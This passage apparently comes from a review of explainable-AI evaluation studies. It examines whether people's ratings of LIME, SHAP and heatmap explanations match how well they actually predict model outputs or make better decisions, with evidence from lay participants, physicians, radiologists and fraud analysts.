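| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |

Only LIME's gain of 11.3 points was significant. The composite had the second-highest rating for both models but hardly helped with the income model. Across the five methods, ratings and gains correlate at about 0.5 for each model, so the averages don't show that ratings are useless, but with so few methods the correlation could easily be due to chance.

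Hase and Bansal tested whether ratings predicted success in the counterfactual test and found no evidence that they did. For film reviews, the 95% confidence interval for raising a rating from 4 to 5 ran from 2.9 percentage points fewer correct predictions to 5.2 more. The result for income was almost the same. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this does not rule out a relationship. If each extra rating point added about 5 percentage points, near the top of the interval, an explanation rated 6 would go with about 15 percentage points more correct predictions than one rated 3, which is more than any method's average gain.

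Hase and Bansal compared students' ratings of explanations with whether the students predicted the model's output correctly afterward, not with whether their predictions improved. Suppose a student gives a 6 to two explanations, one for an output the student had already predicted correctly and one that corrected a mistake. Both count as successes, but only the second explanation helped. Hase and Bansal had the students' earlier predictions for the same cases, so they could have compared the ratings of explanations that corrected mistakes with the ratings of those that did not.

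The researchers asked the students to rate explanations on the reasons behind the model's output, not on agreement with the students' own reasons, and to ignore whether the output was correct. The students may not have fully ignored correctness. For the income model, explanations averaged 5.09 for correct outputs and 4.64 for wrong ones. Hase and Bansal report no significant difference, but if the two averages were independent, their published intervals would put the difference between about 0.1 and 0.8 points.

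Doctors who rate plausibility answer a different question and know much more about the cases, so these results may not apply to them. Doctors could also predict many of a medical model's outputs by diagnosing the patient themselves, as in the Alzheimer's study. To test what doctors have learned about the model, researchers would need to include cases the model gets wrong.

### Heatmaps with a known share of error

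Hase and Bansal did not know how faithful their explanations were. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled faithfulness in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the model and the explanations. They generated curves with either a peak or a valley hidden among similar random ups and downs, and a simulated AI sorted the curves by which of the two they contained. In the most accurate condition, a heatmap marked the whole peak or valley. In the others, they moved the marked region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature.

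The 200 participants were recruited online and had at least a bachelor's degree. They had no relevant expertise, because the task was designed so that prior knowledge would not help. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one accuracy level. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for another 20 without it.

| Share of the marked region on the feature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
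|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Accuracy did not fall significantly further between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They suggest that people may stop benefiting from an explanation below a certain threshold.

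But guessing gives 50% accuracy, and participants in the 70% condition scored only 4.4 points above that, so accuracy had almost no room to fall further. With an easier task, they might have scored 75%, and a difference between the 70% and 55% conditions could have appeared. The experiment shows that errors in an explanation can remove most of its benefit, but how many errors this takes probably depends on the task.

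Even with completely accurate heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe the pattern the AI used.

Participants' ratings were a poor indicator of problems. When heatmaps were 70% and 55% accurate, 40% and 37% of participants, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when heatmaps were 100% accurate. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when heatmaps were completely accurate, but mostly near zero otherwise.

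The low correlations at 70% and 55% were partly inevitable, because most of the variation in scores was luck, which no rating could have predicted. If everyone had guessed on 20 curves, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 points, close to the 13.1 and 12.5 in the table. The 85% condition is better evidence of a mismatch between ratings and scores, because scores varied more than luck would explain and most of the ratings were still almost uncorrelated with them.

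Specialists might do better or worse with inaccurate heatmaps. A cardiologist reading a heart trace could notice an abnormal beat just outside the marked region and work out what the model had used. Another cardiologist, expecting a different abnormality, might find one inside the region and learn the wrong rule. Baer and colleagues leave this question to future research.

### What doctors say and what they do

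A few studies have compared experts' opinions of explanations with their behaviour. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients, sometimes after seeing an AI suggestion, with or without a simple explanation of which features had mattered. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions. However, suggestions with an explanation influenced prescriptions no more than suggestions alone, so there may have been little influence for the doctors' opinions to predict.

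*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked in a simulated ward. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not noticeably more at the explanations beside the unsafe ones. Their usefulness ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. With one average per physician, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.46 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Physicians may also need only a glance to benefit from a good explanation, so looking at it briefly does not necessarily mean they found it unhelpful.

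Experts can value a heatmap even if it doesn't improve their diagnoses. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, three of four radiologists valued heatmaps for checking the quality of the algorithm, although the heatmaps alone did not significantly raise their diagnostic accuracy. The radiologists also reported revising their first decision when the algorithm was 70–80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible. If the algorithm was wrong in such a case, the plausible heatmap would have been misleading.

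### Fraud analysts and a more realistic test

The most detailed comparison of experts' opinions with their performance comes from two studies of the same three professional fraud analysts. They review online purchases that a model has scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts approved or declined purchases in three stages, first with the purchase data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and then with an explanation as well. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees.

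Half of the purchases in this study were fraudulent. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone.

The analysts gave TreeInterpreter the most positive answers about usefulness. Of the three methods, it led to the fastest decisions but the least accurate ones, although the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. They liked LIME least, and their decisions were slowest with it. Their opinions therefore matched the speed of their decisions better than the accuracy.

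*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in practice, and the analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases. The researchers also added two controls, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features such as the last two digits of an internet address.

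The study measured the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through wrong decisions. With its settings, declining a genuine $100 purchase costs $80 on average, because the customer may not pay another way and may never return. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud.

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
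|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because approving every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue. None of the explanations significantly changed the loss compared with the score alone, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts' decisions.

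The reported times may overstate how long the analysts spent, because the researchers added ten minutes for every case the analysts passed on. If the published averages include this penalty, as the description implies, the analysts spent about 38 seconds per purchase with the score alone, 42 to 49 seconds with a real explanation, about 49 seconds with the random features, and about 53 seconds with the irrelevant ones. By these estimates, the analysts took longer with any explanation than with the score alone, even when the explanation contained no useful information.

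Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations increased accuracy, but not significantly. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that increase as significant and present their own results as drastically different. The effect of the risk score reversed more clearly between the two studies. It lowered accuracy in the first (p = 0.08, with a significance threshold of 0.1) and raised it in the second (p = 0.03). By the new measure, however, this improvement did not significantly reduce the merchant's losses.

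The analysts' confidence did not match their performance. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score, and adding a real explanation raised the share by more than 10 percentage points. They also felt better informed. Anyone judging the explanations by these answers would have recommended them, even though they slowed the analysts down without measurably improving their decisions.

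The analysts did recognise bad explanations, unlike the online participants who were equally satisfied with empty and informative ones. When the explanations showed random or irrelevant features, the analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone, and they rated the available information as worse than when they had only the purchase data. However, recognising bad explanations did not lead to significantly different losses.

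Only three analysts were available for this work, so the results may reflect their particular habits. All three saw the conditions in the same order, starting with the data alone and ending with the random and irrelevant features. Practice could therefore explain some of the rise in confidence, though not its fall at the end. SHAP came first among the explanations, so the analysts may have been slower with it partly because they were still learning to read the charts. Giving them practice with each kind of explanation, then mixing the kinds from one purchase to the next, would have spread these effects evenly.
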